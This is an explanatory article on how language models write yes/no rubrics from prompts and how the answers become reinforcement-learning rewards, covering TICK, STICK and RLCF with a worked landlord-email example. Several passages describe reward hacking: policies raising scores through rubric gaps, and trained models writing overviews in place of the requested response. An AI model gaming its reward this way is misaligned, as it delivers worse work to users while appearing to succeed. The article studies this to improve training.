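# Rubrics generated from the prompt alone: yes/no criteria and their use as reinforcement-learning rewards

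## How a prompt becomes a yes/no rubric, and a rubric a reward

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists what an assessor should look for in a piece of work. The term comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. Researchers who build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adopted rubrics first to test their models and, more recently, to train them. In its simplest form, the method needs no human marker. One model reads a user's request, called the prompt, and writes yes/no questions about what a good response should contain. Another model answers those questions for each response, and the share of "yes" answers is the score used to train a third model.

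Reinforcement learning is one of the main tools of post-training, the further training a language model gets after pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. This gives it most of its knowledge but does not by itself make it good at answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then went on to discuss gambling regulation and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had been post-trained, answered in two sentences.

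In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes a response, some procedure assigns the response a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded responses more probable. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, defines the objective as the average reward minus a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference copy. Subtracting this penalty discourages the policy from changing too much as it is trained to earn a higher reward.

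For some tasks, the reward is easy to compute. A script can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or run a program against a set of tests. Most chatbot requests can't be checked this way. A letter of complaint, for example, has no single correct version for a script to match, and two good letters may have hardly a sentence in common.

Before rubrics, developers used two other methods to score responses. One is a reward model, a network trained on human choices between pairs of responses to predict which response people would prefer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that reward models need large volumes of these comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. The other method is to ask a language model for a mark out of ten. The standard then stays hidden inside the model, and the marks are often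 inconsistent, according to *The Rules of the Game*, a May 2026 survey by Liu, Jin and colleagues. A rubric puts the standard in writing, so a person can read and correct it.

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the standard. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes three levels from educational assessment. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark. An analytic rubric gives a separate mark for each dimension, such as content, tone and length. An atomic rubric, such as a yes/no rubric, reduces each criterion to a single proposition that the marker judges true or false of the response.

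Experts can write atomic criteria, and in medicine they have done so on a large scale. For HealthBench, a test of how models handle medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation. Chen and colleagues, who cite these figures, call the cost of expert writing prohibitive. The cost of a fixed test can be spread over every model evaluated on it, but in training each new prompt needs its own rubric. The medical training set that Gunjal and colleagues assembled has 20,166 prompts, for which a language model wrote about 155,000 criteria. At the HealthBench average of 185 criteria per physician, writing that many would have taken about 835 physicians.

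### From the prompt to a number

The cheapest way to replace the experts is direct generation, in which a language model, the generator, writes the rubric from the prompt alone. Lambert reproduces a short set of instructions for the generator. Each criterion must test one thing, be as objective as possible, and make sense without outside context. Criteria should not overlap. For each one, the generator gives a reason, then the criterion, then a whole-number weight from 1 to 10. The instructions end with a slot for the user's prompt, which is the only input.

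Suppose the prompt asks for an email of at most 100 words that asks a landlord to repair the heating, which broke on Monday. A generator might return this rubric:

- Does the email ask the landlord to repair the heating? (weight 5)
- Does it give Monday as the day the heating broke? (weight 4)
- Is it 100 words long or shorter? (weight 3)
- Is it polite? (weight 2)

The criteria about the repair, the day and the length come from the prompt, but the generator added politeness based on a general idea of how tenants write to landlords. Even a rubric drawn from the prompt alone therefore contains some guesswork about what the user wants.

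A language model, called the judge, then decides whether a response meets each criterion. It can check the criteria one at a time or all in one call. Checking them one at a time is slow. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to every prompt in training, and their rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so this method takes an average of 120 separate verdicts each time a prompt comes up.

The last step is arithmetic. Let cⱼ be 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and let wⱼ be that criterion's weight. The reward is

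r = (Σ wⱼcⱼ) / (Σ wⱼ)

or the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. The division keeps every reward between 0 and 1 (so long as no weight is negative), which makes prompts with long rubrics comparable with prompts that have short ones. With equal weights the formula gives the plain share of criteria met. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the script which checks a mathematics answer is a special case: a rubric with one criterion, of weight 1, that the answer matches the known one.

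A generated rubric may need to penalize a common mistake, but a negative weight would disrupt the scoring scale. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase such criteria positively, for example "the response avoids misinformation", so that a response without the mistake earns the points.

### Four emails to a landlord

Most work on rubrics uses the reward to train the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the response's advantage, which measures its reward relative to the rest of the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the change is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

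Of four sample emails, one meets all four criteria, one fails only the 100-word limit, one fails only by leaving out Monday, and one fails both. The criteria's weights sum to 14, and the emails' rewards average 0.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

| Email | Weight met | Reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | All-or-nothing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 14 of 14 | 1.00 | +1.40 | 1 | +1.73 |
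| Too long | 11 of 14 | 0.79 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.58 |
| No Monday | 10 of 14 | 0.71 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Too long, no Monday | 7 of 14 | 0.50 | −1.40 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the weighted sum, the policy moves strongly towards the complete email and strongly away from the one with two faults. It moves slightly towards the overlong email and slightly away from the one without Monday. Those last two differ in sign only because the generator gave the day a weight of 4 and the length a weight of 3, and nobody asked the tenant which fault matters more. If the weights were swapped, the signs would be reversed, and with equal weights both emails would have an advantage of zero.

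The right-hand columns show a stricter rule, all-or-nothing credit, under which a response earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. The three faulty emails now all earn 0, so the policy learns that the complete email is better than the others, but not which of the others came close.

The two rules differ more when the policy is weak. If the complete email is removed from the group, the remaining three all earn 0 under all-or-nothing credit, and GRPO learns nothing from the prompt. Under the weighted sum, their advantages become +0.98 for the overlong email, +0.39 for the email without Monday, and −1.37 for the email with both faults. This gives GRPO something to learn, but part of it is dubious. The policy was moving away from the email without Monday when the group included the complete email, but now that email is encouraged because the other two are equally flawed or worse.

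*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) and other papers on instruction following treat the choice between all-or-nothing and partial credit as a dilemma. *Rubrics to Tokens* finds difficulties with using either all-or-nothing credit or the constraint satisfaction rate, which scores a response by its individual constraints, as a reward. Experiments so far tend to favour all-or-nothing credit. When He and colleagues trained a model to follow complicated instructions under different rules, it scored 58.1 with all-or-nothing credit, 53.6 with fractional credit and 55.7 with a mixture. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a smaller and cleaner test, in which partial credit could hold training back. Each prompt carried two constraints, such as that the response must start with a verb, and a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained with GRPO on a reward of either 0.5 for each constraint met or 1 for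 meeting both and 0 otherwise.

These results come from tasks where the user sets explicit constraints and a response that breaks any of them has failed. They apply less well to a rubric that mixes demands with guesses, because under an all-or-nothing rule a response that fails the guessed criterion about politeness loses the whole reward, just as it would for ignoring the request for a repair. The rule also compounds the judge's errors. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each of ten criteria, and its errors are independent, a perfect response will pass all ten only about 60% of the time.

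A third way to score is to give the judge the prompt, the response and the complete rubric, and have it return a single mark instead of summing scores for each criterion. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, labels such as "Essential" and "Optional" replace numerical weights, so nobody has to decide whether a criterion is worth a 4 or a 3. The judge's mark from 1 to 10 becomes a reward between 0 and 1. The single mark doesn't show how much each missed criterion lowered it, and Liu and colleagues prefer explicit sums for this reason, although Gunjal and colleagues got their best-trained models with the single mark.

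Rubrics can also be used to train a model without computing rewards during training. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) explain that the criterion scores then yield a preference instead of a reward, and a loss on pairs replaces the reward-driven update. The landlord's emails, scored 1.00 and 0.50, would make one such pair. The judge can score the responses before training begins, so it doesn't need to score new ones at every step. But basic DPO ignores the size of the gap between scores. A pair scored 0.79 and 0.71, a difference of one point of weight, would count as much as the pair of emails, which is a reason to keep only pairs whose scores are far apart.

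### What the prompt leaves out

This arithmetic assumes that both the judge and the rubric are reliable. *MetaRubric* (October 2026), which uses essentially the same weighted sum of binary verdicts, states that training on such a reward presupposes that a higher score from the judge means a response that better fulfils the rubric. Even a judge that returns a correct verdict on every criterion can reward the wrong email if the criteria omit something that matters.

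The heating example shows how easily this happens. If the landlord agrees to the repair, a repairer will need to get in, so a useful email would give times when they can enter. The policy cannot know the tenant's schedule, so it could leave a marked blank for those times instead. The prompt doesn't mention access. If access is the only requirement missing from the rubric, the rubric contains four of the five requirements that matter, and its coverage is 80%.

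Even with 80% coverage, the missing 20% can reverse the ranking. Suppose the overlong email is too long because it says when the tenant is at home, and the other three don't mention access. If we add a fifth criterion for access times with a weight of 4, the overlong email earns 15 of 18 points, or 0.83, and the email that met all the original criteria earns 14, or 0.78. Their advantages become +1.09 and +0.78, compared with +0.20 and +1.40 under the original rubric. The policy was therefore learning mainly from an email after which the tenant will have to exchange more messages. An email that gave the times within 100 words would beat both, but the original rubric doesn't reward including the times. Gaps in coverage can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises while its emails get worse.

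A generator could produce a criterion about access times unaided, just as it produced the one about politeness. Chen and colleagues put such criteria, which cover what users expect but never state, in a separate class. In Liu and colleagues' view, the weakness of direct generation is that coverage depends on what the model happens to list in a single call, and no later step detects an omission. They also see a problem with criteria that are correct but vacuous. Without a good and a bad response to compare, the generator has no basis for choosing criteria that distinguish them. Almost any email to a landlord will be polite, and a criterion that every response meets adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't affect the differences between rewards that GRPO relies on.

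Other methods therefore give the generator more than the prompt. In reference-guided generation, it also receives a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model and treated as exemplary. If the reference email offers Thursday morning for a visit, the generator is likely to write a criterion about access. Gunjal and colleagues use this method. They instruct the generator to write 7 to 20 criteria, graded from essential to optional with a further category for pitfalls, and tell it that the reference is ideal but not necessarily exhaustive. In candidate-based generation, the generator receives several sample emails of varying quality and can notice that one of them contains no request. In contrastive generation, it receives a better and a worse email and looks for the differences between them. Each addition takes extra work to obtain and introduces bias, because the generator can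 still overlook whatever the reference answer or the samples lack.

The labels used in the literature do not match these distinctions exactly. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) presents a software library that reimplements published methods, and sorts those methods into five types of generator. Direct and contrastive generators write a new checklist for every input, while the other three types write one checklist for a whole dataset. Deductive generators break down quality dimensions that experts have defined, inductive generators derive criteria from reviewers' comments, and interactive generators draw on sessions in which people and models think aloud as they assess. A checklist for a whole dataset of emails could include politeness, but not a detail specific to one prompt, such as a mention of Monday.

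Zhou and Tan's "direct" type covers generators that receive only the prompt and generators that also receive a reference answer. Their "contrastive" type covers generators that receive sample responses and generators that receive preference pairs. Specialists can also disagree about what a generator receives. For the direct version of RLCF (reinforcement learning from checklist feedback), a 2025 training method, Zhou and Tan list a reference answer among the inputs, while Liu and colleagues list only the prompt.

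Zhou and Tan also compared checklists written from the prompt alone with checklists written after the generator had compared sample responses of varying quality. GPT-5 mini wrote the checklists, and GPT-5 applied them to 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is the preferred one. The prompt-only checklists gave the preferred response the higher score in 75 pairs and the lower score in 10, with 15 ties. The checklists written with samples gave it the higher score in 70 pairs and the lower score in 16, with 14 ties. The difference is too small to rank the methods, but it gives no sign that the samples helped. The test also used existing responses, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones and is optimized to meet the criteria that score them.

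## TICK: grading answers with questions written from the instruction

*TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024) is an early description of direct generation. It introduced TICK (Targeted Instruct-evaluation with Checklists), a method for grading models rather than training them. A language model writes a checklist from the instruction alone, and a judge then applies it to each response, also without a reference answer.

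Two slightly older projects had already tried parts of this. For *InFoBench*, a test of how well models follow instructions, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction, which produced eight questions, asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. If one review has two sentences, the answer to the question about review length is "no". One expert wrote each set and another checked it, and they continued until both found the instruction natural and the questions clear and limited to one requirement each. A model's score is the number of "yes" answers across the whole test divided by the number of questions, so an instruction with eight questions counts four times as much as one with two.

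Breaking the instructions into questions made human graders more consistent. Three experts graded five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, first with marks from 1 to 5 and then by answering the questions. Qin and colleagues converted both sets of grades into verdicts on pairs of responses (first better, second better or equal) and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.284 for the marks and 0.532 for the questions. The experts had already read the responses once before they answered the questions, which may explain some of the rise. GPT-4, given the same questions, matched the experts' majority answer 89% of the time and cost $19.40, compared with $1,416 for the experts. Experts still had to write the questions, and Qin and colleagues suggested automating this in future work.

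*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to write some of the questions, but for general qualities of a text instead of individual instructions. People choose a quality such as fluency, divide it into narrower parts, and write a few starting questions, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" A model then adds variants and filters out poor ones, and the finished list applies to every text in the dataset. On a summarization test, agreement among twelve judge models (Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa) was 0.48 with these questions and 0.09 when the judges gave marks using G-Eval, an established method. When a model also divided up the qualities, it often strayed from the test's definitions and confused coherence with fluency, so Lee and colleagues left that step to people. In TICK, a model writes the entire list of questions itself, with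 a new list for each instruction.

### The prompt and the pass rate

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reprints the prompt that TICK gives its generator, without the worked examples. The generator first analyses the instruction, then writes questions for which "yes" always means success. The questions should cover everything directly relevant, leave out anything that isn't clearly relevant, avoid vague wording and reuse the instruction's phrasing where possible. Criteria can come from the instruction or be "generally sensible" for that kind of task, so the generator could ask whether the email to the landlord is polite.

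The prompt also says that most checklists should have between two and eight questions. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) kept this range when it reused the template. The limit can restrict coverage of a long instruction. For the hotel reviews, the experts needed eight questions just to cover the stated requirements, which would leave no room for unstated ones.

A response's score is its pass rate, the share of questions answered "yes". To compare two responses, TICK scores each separately and prefers the one with the higher pass rate, so the judge can't favour whichever comes first, a known bias of model judges. All questions count equally, so an email that forgets to ask for the repair loses no more than one that is rude. The scores are also coarse. Checklists that Furuhashi and colleagues generated with TICK's prompt averaged about five questions, and five questions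 allow only six different scores.

### Do models write the questions people would write?

Cook and colleagues asked trained annotators to write checklists for a set of instructions and compared them with checklists that language models wrote for the same instructions. They looked at how similar the two sets were and whether they led to similar pass rates, and concluded that models can reliably write good checklists tailored to an instruction. This is a reasonable test of whether a model interprets an instruction as a person would. But the annotators also worked from the instruction, so the comparison can't reveal requirements that both they and the model missed.

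Furuhashi and colleagues later compared 116 expert-written questions with 158 generated by GPT-4o on InFoBench. They counted 67 expert questions (58%) with an equivalent among the generated ones, and 104 generated questions (66%) with an equivalent among the experts'. The questions that only the experts wrote mostly checked the output's format, while those that only the model wrote often covered something the instruction left unstated but that mattered to the response's quality. The 58% is at best a rough guide to coverage, because the researchers had selected the generated questions for their effect on a judge's scores, and a complete checklist might have contained more matches. *RubricBench*, a later benchmark, tests model-written criteria against human-written ones more directly.

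Cook and colleagues' main grading result compares a model's preferences between pairs of responses with people's preferences on the same pairs. The model judged each pair either by scoring both responses directly or by using TICK. Its verdict exactly matched the human one on 46.4% of pairs with direct scoring and 52.2% with TICK, so it still disagreed with people on almost half the pairs when using TICK. Random guessing would match a third of the time if the possible verdicts are first better, second better and equal.

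These figures are for judges from 2024. In the newer test by Zhou and Tan, which used their version of TICK with GPT-5 as the judge, prompt-only checklists favoured the preferred response in 75 of 100 pairs. The two results aren't directly comparable, because every pair in the newer test has a definite winner. Zhou and Tan also didn't have GPT-5 score the responses without a checklist, so we can't tell how much of the 75% is due to the checklist and how much to a better judge.

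Cook and colleagues also tested the generated checklists with human raters, who scored responses to real user requests from WildBench. Agreement among the raters rose from 0.194 without checklists to 0.256 with them. The raters still gave an overall score, using the checklist as an aid, whereas InFoBench's score came directly from the experts' answers to the questions. That may be one reason the gain was smaller than InFoBench's, though the raters and tasks also differed.

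### STICK: a model that checks its own work

In a variant called STICK (Self-TICK), a model writes a checklist for an instruction, grades its own response against it, and uses the results to revise the response. It can repeat this process. STICK raised scores on LiveBench's reasoning tasks by 7.8 percentage points. LiveBench marks responses against known answers, so the gain can't have come just from satisfying the model's own checklist.

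STICK can also choose among responses instead of revising one. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses to the same instruction, grades each with its checklist, and keeps the one with the highest pass rate. This raised performance on WildBench by 6.3 points. That gain is less independent of the selection method than the LiveBench result, because WildBench also relies on checklists, with five to ten items per task written by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

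Later work found smaller gains from self-correction with checklists. In *ProgCo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a checklist method as a baseline for their own technique, in which the model checks its answer by writing a small program and simulating its execution. With up to three rounds of checklist correction, GPT-4o improved from 82.99% to 85.77% on IFEval, a test of instructions that a script can verify. On two sets of math problems, its scores fell slightly, from 95.07% to 95.00% and from 77.2% to 77.0%. Another baseline, in which the model reflected on its answer without a checklist, also reached 85.77% on IFEval. Song and colleagues argue that checklists tend to test superficial points one by one and can't express more complicated checks, and that models are too confident in their answers to detect their own errors.

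A model that is told what is wrong with its response can usually fix it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems, with checklists that averaged about ten items. For most problems, models wrote the checklist with access to a reference answer, and the researchers corrected it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points over five turns when it had to find its own faults. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points, reaching 98.4%, when each new turn included the checklist items it had failed. A checklist that a model writes for itself can give similar guidance, but only about faults the model can anticipate without the reference answer.

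The 98.4% score came from a judge that used the same checklist items the model had received as feedback, so the score mostly measures how well the model can meet criteria it has seen. In reinforcement learning, the policy never reads the criteria, but the reward still pushes it towards meeting them.

The later paper *Ask, Don't Judge* introduces BinEval, which generates yes/no questions from a task prompt, combines the answers into scores for several aspects of quality, and uses the individual answers as feedback for revision.

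### When a checklist doesn't help the judge

Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether checklists improve grading at all, and whether a judge needs one for every response. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways. The baseline prompt was similar to TICK's but shorter. The second and third methods asked for 0.5 and 1.5 times as many questions as the baseline had produced. In the fourth, GPT-4o rated and rewrote its baseline checklist. The fifth, called Specify, told GPT-4o to consider possible answers when writing the questions. The sixth used TICK's own prompt without the examples.

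Specify changes what a checklist contains. For the derivative of 2x² + 5x, the baseline produced a question about whether the response correctly applies the power rule to 2x², while Specify produced one about whether the response reaches 4x + 5. The generator had solved the problem and put its solution in the checklist, effectively as a reference answer. This makes grading easier if the solution is right, but if it is wrong, responses with the same mistake score higher.

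The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the pairwise test, they chose which response was better in each of 885 pairs from LLMBar, a dataset on which human annotators agree more than 90% of the time. In the direct-scoring test, they used a scale of 1 to 5 to score 250 InFoBench responses that three experts had already marked. Each judge evaluated every case ten times.

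The researchers then tried using checklists selectively. They first collected ten verdicts from the judge without a checklist, and used one only if those verdicts were inconsistent. If the verdicts split seven to three between two responses, for example, the inconsistency was 3, which would trigger the checklist if the threshold was 3 or lower. For direct scoring, they measured inconsistency by the standard deviation of the ten marks.

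| | Pairwise comparison | Direct scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Significant differences from selective use (8 judges × 6 methods) | 20 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Judges for which using no checklist was the worst option | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Judges for which using no checklist was the best option | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The 20 significant results came from only four judges. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B had significant differences with all six methods, Qwen2.5 7B with five and Qwen2.5 32B with three. The other four judges had none, and model size doesn't explain the split. No method of writing checklists was consistently the best. In pairwise comparison, TICK's prompt was the best option for three of the judges, but in direct scoring it was the worst for one.

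The direct-scoring result is less damaging to TICK than it looks, for two reasons. First, the judges answered the checklist questions but then chose the final mark themselves, whereas TICK calculates the score from the answers, so the experiment tested checklists as an aid to a judge's overall impression. Second, the human marks were an unreliable standard. The experts' marks correlated with each other at only 0.353 on the easier half of InFoBench and 0.519 on the harder half, which limits how closely a judge could agree with them.

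The researchers also looked for harmful questions by removing them one at a time. They called a question negative if the average score from Qwen2.5 7B moved closer to the human score without it. In checklists that had made this judge's scores worse overall, about 40% of the questions were negative, although most had only a small effect. The researchers read the 204 negative questions with the largest effects and found 177 reasonable. Most of those 177 matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks. The researchers suggest that the human scores may be partly at fault, since they don't always follow clear criteria.

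Some questions are more doubtful. One InFoBench task is to name the programming language of a line of code. The generated checklist includes a question about whether the response identifies the "printf" function as characteristic of C, although the task didn't require an explanation. People gave the response 5 out of 5, as did Qwen2.5 7B without the checklist, but Qwen gave it a lower score with the checklist.

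### Why good grading questions can make a bad reward

In grading, the printf question only lowers one response's score, but in training it would teach the policy to explain its evidence whenever someone asks it to identify a language, whether or not the person wants an explanation. Measuring agreement with human preferences can't reveal this problem, because the responses used weren't written to satisfy the checklist. Among those responses, the ones that mention printf may well be better on average, because a model that knows C is more likely to mention it. Once the policy is rewarded for the mention itself, it can mention printf without knowing C any better, so the mention becomes a weaker sign of quality.

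Best-of-N selection puts some of this pressure on the questions, but it only chooses among responses the unchanged model already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so responses that exploit a flaw in the checklist can go from rare to common over many updates.

An agreement rate also counts a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" equally, though they can affect training differently. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), drawing on earlier work, notes that rewarding a bad response often harms reinforcement learning more than failing to reward a good one. For example, a judge that accepts any confident explanation as correct could agree with people on most existing pairs, but then reward the policy for sounding confident during training.

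The responses being compared are also more alike in training. InFoBench's five models ranged from Alpaca-7B, a small early open model, to GPT-4, and even a crude checklist can separate responses that far apart. GRPO compares responses from a single policy. If they all pass every question, the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if people would find one response much better.

Poor agreement with human scores doesn't prove that a question would make a bad reward, either, as the 177 reasonable questions show. The only way to find out is to train a model on the checklists and evaluate it by other means. Lee and colleagues explicitly left training out of the scope of CheckEval. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* introduced RLCF, which trains models on checklists and uses TICK's approach as one of its two ways of writing them.

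## RLCF: training on checklists written with and without sample answers

RLCF extended TICK's use of checklists from grading to training. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (July 2025), Viswanathan and colleagues wrote checklists for 130,000 user requests, scored a model's responses against them and trained the model on the scores. To their knowledge, nobody had used checklists this way in reinforcement learning. They also wrote checklists both with and without sample answers in view and trained a model on each kind, which gives some evidence of what is lost when a generator sees only the prompt.

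The requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers removed conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, to generate the checklists. In the direct method, which comes from TICK, the model extracted a checklist from the request. Zhou and Tan's inventory lists a reference answer as an additional input, but Viswanathan and colleagues mention only the request.

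In the candidate-based method, four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, first answered the request. The generator then read their answers, wrote a checklist of all the ways a response could fail, and rated each item's importance from 0 to 100. The method treats a requirement as anything whose absence makes a response fail, so weak answers are useful because they show what can be missing. The researchers used this method for all 130,000 requests and named the resulting dataset WildChecklists.

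### Yes/no questions with graded answers

Every item on an RLCF checklist is a yes/no question, but the judge, again Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores the response on each item from 0 to 100. Under its instructions, 100 is only for an optimal response, 75 can be given to one with room for minor improvements, and 0 must be given to one with a critical error on the point in question. The researchers average 25 scores from the judge for each item.

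Two polite emails might therefore score 97 and 91 for politeness, where a binary verdict would give both a 1. Graded scores can separate responses that are almost equally good, but they also bring back some of the vagueness that yes/no questions are supposed to remove, because the checklist doesn't define the difference between 91 and 97.

Language models are bad at counting, so for some items a program also checks the response. A model writes the program only if it is certain that code can test the item exactly. The researchers tell the model that a reliable human expert will handle everything else, though the judge actually does this, and advise it to decline 95% of the time. The program returns 0 or 100, and the researchers average this with the judge's score. For example, if an email must stay within 100 words but has 104, the judge might give it 80 and the program 0, so the item scores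 40.

The two checks can compensate for each other's mistakes. One WildChat user wanted "Hello how are you doing?" translated into Spanish, and one response was a jumble of several languages. The program gave it 100, the same as a correct translation, while the judge gave it 0.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the policy, wrote two responses to each request. The response with the higher weighted average became the preferred one, and the other became the rejected one. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item, so two emails with similar total scores could stay in the training set if only one mentioned Monday. Selecting pairs by total score worked about as well when the researchers discarded 20% or 40% of them, so this filter doesn't explain RLCF's results. Performance fell sharply under either rule when they discarded 90%.

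They then trained the policy with DPO, which took about three hours on eight H100 GPUs. Scoring the responses had taken 92 hours on the same hardware. Using five judge samples per item instead of 25 would have cut the scoring time to 40 hours, with similar results on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistent gains on FollowBench, a test with up to five constraints per instruction.

RLCF is therefore only a partial test of rewards made from binary verdicts. Its scores are graded, and it trains on a fixed set of response pairs. Responses the policy writes later in training are never scored, so it has less opportunity to find a loophole in a checklist and increasingly exploit it.

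### Overviews instead of answers

In early experiments, models trained on checklists still sometimes learned to earn reward by writing a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. For the email to the landlord, such an overview might be: "The email politely asks for the heating to be repaired and mentions that it broke on Monday." This covers the repair and the day, is polite, and is well under 100 words, but the tenant can't send it. A checklist for an email can easily omit the requirement that the response be an email.

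Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding a "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires that the response address the request directly, "without excessive or off-topic information", and that its tone suit the context. They adapted the idea from earlier work on reward models, in which researchers added three hand-chosen instructions to deal with a similar problem.

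To calculate the effect in the landlord example, suppose the checklist gives the repair a weight of 100, Monday 80, the word limit 60 and politeness 40, and that every item scores either 0 or 100.

| Response | Score without the universal requirement | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of the email | 100% | 74% |
| Real email without Monday | 71% | 79% |
| Real email, too long and without Monday | 50% | 63% |

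The overview now scores lower than a real email with one fault, but still higher than one with two faults. A fixed weight can discourage this kind of response without ruling it out, and the weight has less influence as the checklist gets longer.

The universal requirement also breaks the researchers' own rule that each item should test one thing. More importantly, people added it after seeing what trained models did, instead of deriving it from any of the prompts. The paper gives no results without it, so its contribution to RLCF's success is unknown. The judge's instructions repeat both parts of the requirement before each item, so directness and tone may affect other scores too, although they also include a direction to focus on the question at hand.

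### Do sample answers improve the checklist?

Before training on the two kinds of checklist, the researchers evaluated them for four qualities. A natural checklist contains only items that follow from the instruction. An objective one can be checked without much interpretation, a comprehensive one covers most of what matters, and an atomic one tests a single aspect with each item. The researchers manually rated checklists for 50 instructions from the easier half of InFoBench. GPT-4o rated checklists for all 500 InFoBench instructions without being shown which method had produced each checklist.

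| Quality | Direct, rated by hand | Candidate-based, rated by hand | Direct, rated by GPT-4o | Candidate-based, rated by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Objectiveness | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Naturalness | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Preferred overall | 38.0% | 56.0% | 40.6% | 51.2% |

The largest difference is in atomicity as rated by hand, where direct checklists scored 68 and those written with sample answers scored 90. Direct checklists apparently tend to copy compound requirements from the instruction without splitting them. GPT-4o gave both methods almost full marks, so either it failed to detect the problem or the problem is concentrated in the 50 easier instructions.

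The two sets of ratings disagree on comprehensiveness, which is the closest of these qualities to coverage. The candidate-based checklists scored 8 points higher when rated by hand but 4.4 points lower when rated by GPT-4o. Viswanathan and colleagues describe the trends in the two evaluations as consistent, but the trends for comprehensiveness are not. The different sets of instructions may explain this. Another explanation may be that sample answers lead the generator to focus on the mistakes in them and omit requirements that all the samples met. Such an omission would do no harm at first, but it could matter if the policy stopped meeting one of those requirements later in training.

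The candidate-based checklists did better overall in both the human and GPT-4o evaluations. People preferred them for 28 instructions and the alternative for 19, with three undecided. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's result is less likely to be chance because it covers 500 instructions, but its judgments don't always match people's. It barely distinguished the checklists on atomicity, where people saw the clearest difference.

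### What happened after training

The paper's most useful comparison is between policies trained on the two kinds of checklist. In another experiment, which serves as a control, the same judge model scored responses from 0 to 100 without a checklist, using a nearly identical prompt and again averaging 25 samples.

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
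| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| Direct checklists | 75.8 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| Candidate-based checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

The FollowBench figures are hard satisfaction rates, the average share of instructions for which the response meets every constraint. The IFEval figures average four accuracy measures. The paper reports an average of 76.9 for direct checklists, but the four measures (74.3, 69.5, 81.5 and 77.9) average 75.8. With that correction, training on candidate-based checklists scores 2.8 points higher on IFEval than training on direct ones, instead of 1.7, and training on direct checklists lowers the policy's score by 1.5 points instead of 0.4.

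On InFoBench, direct checklists raised the score by 6.2 points, or about 140 of the benchmark's 2,250 questions, while using the judge without a checklist lowered it by 2 points. Direct and candidate-based checklists differed by 0.2 points, or four or five questions. Direct checklists should do best on this benchmark because experts wrote its questions by splitting up the instruction, as a direct generator does. On FollowBench, direct checklists helped a little and candidate-based ones helped more.

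The IFEval results deserve less weight. Viswanathan and colleagues note that all the models they trained showed moderate variance on this benchmark, and that slight differences are probably noise. They don't report repeated training runs for the comparison. The 1.3-point gain for candidate-based checklists and the 1.5-point loss for direct ones could easily be noise. The 2.5-point gap on FollowBench might be more reliable, but it also seems to come from one trained model for each method.

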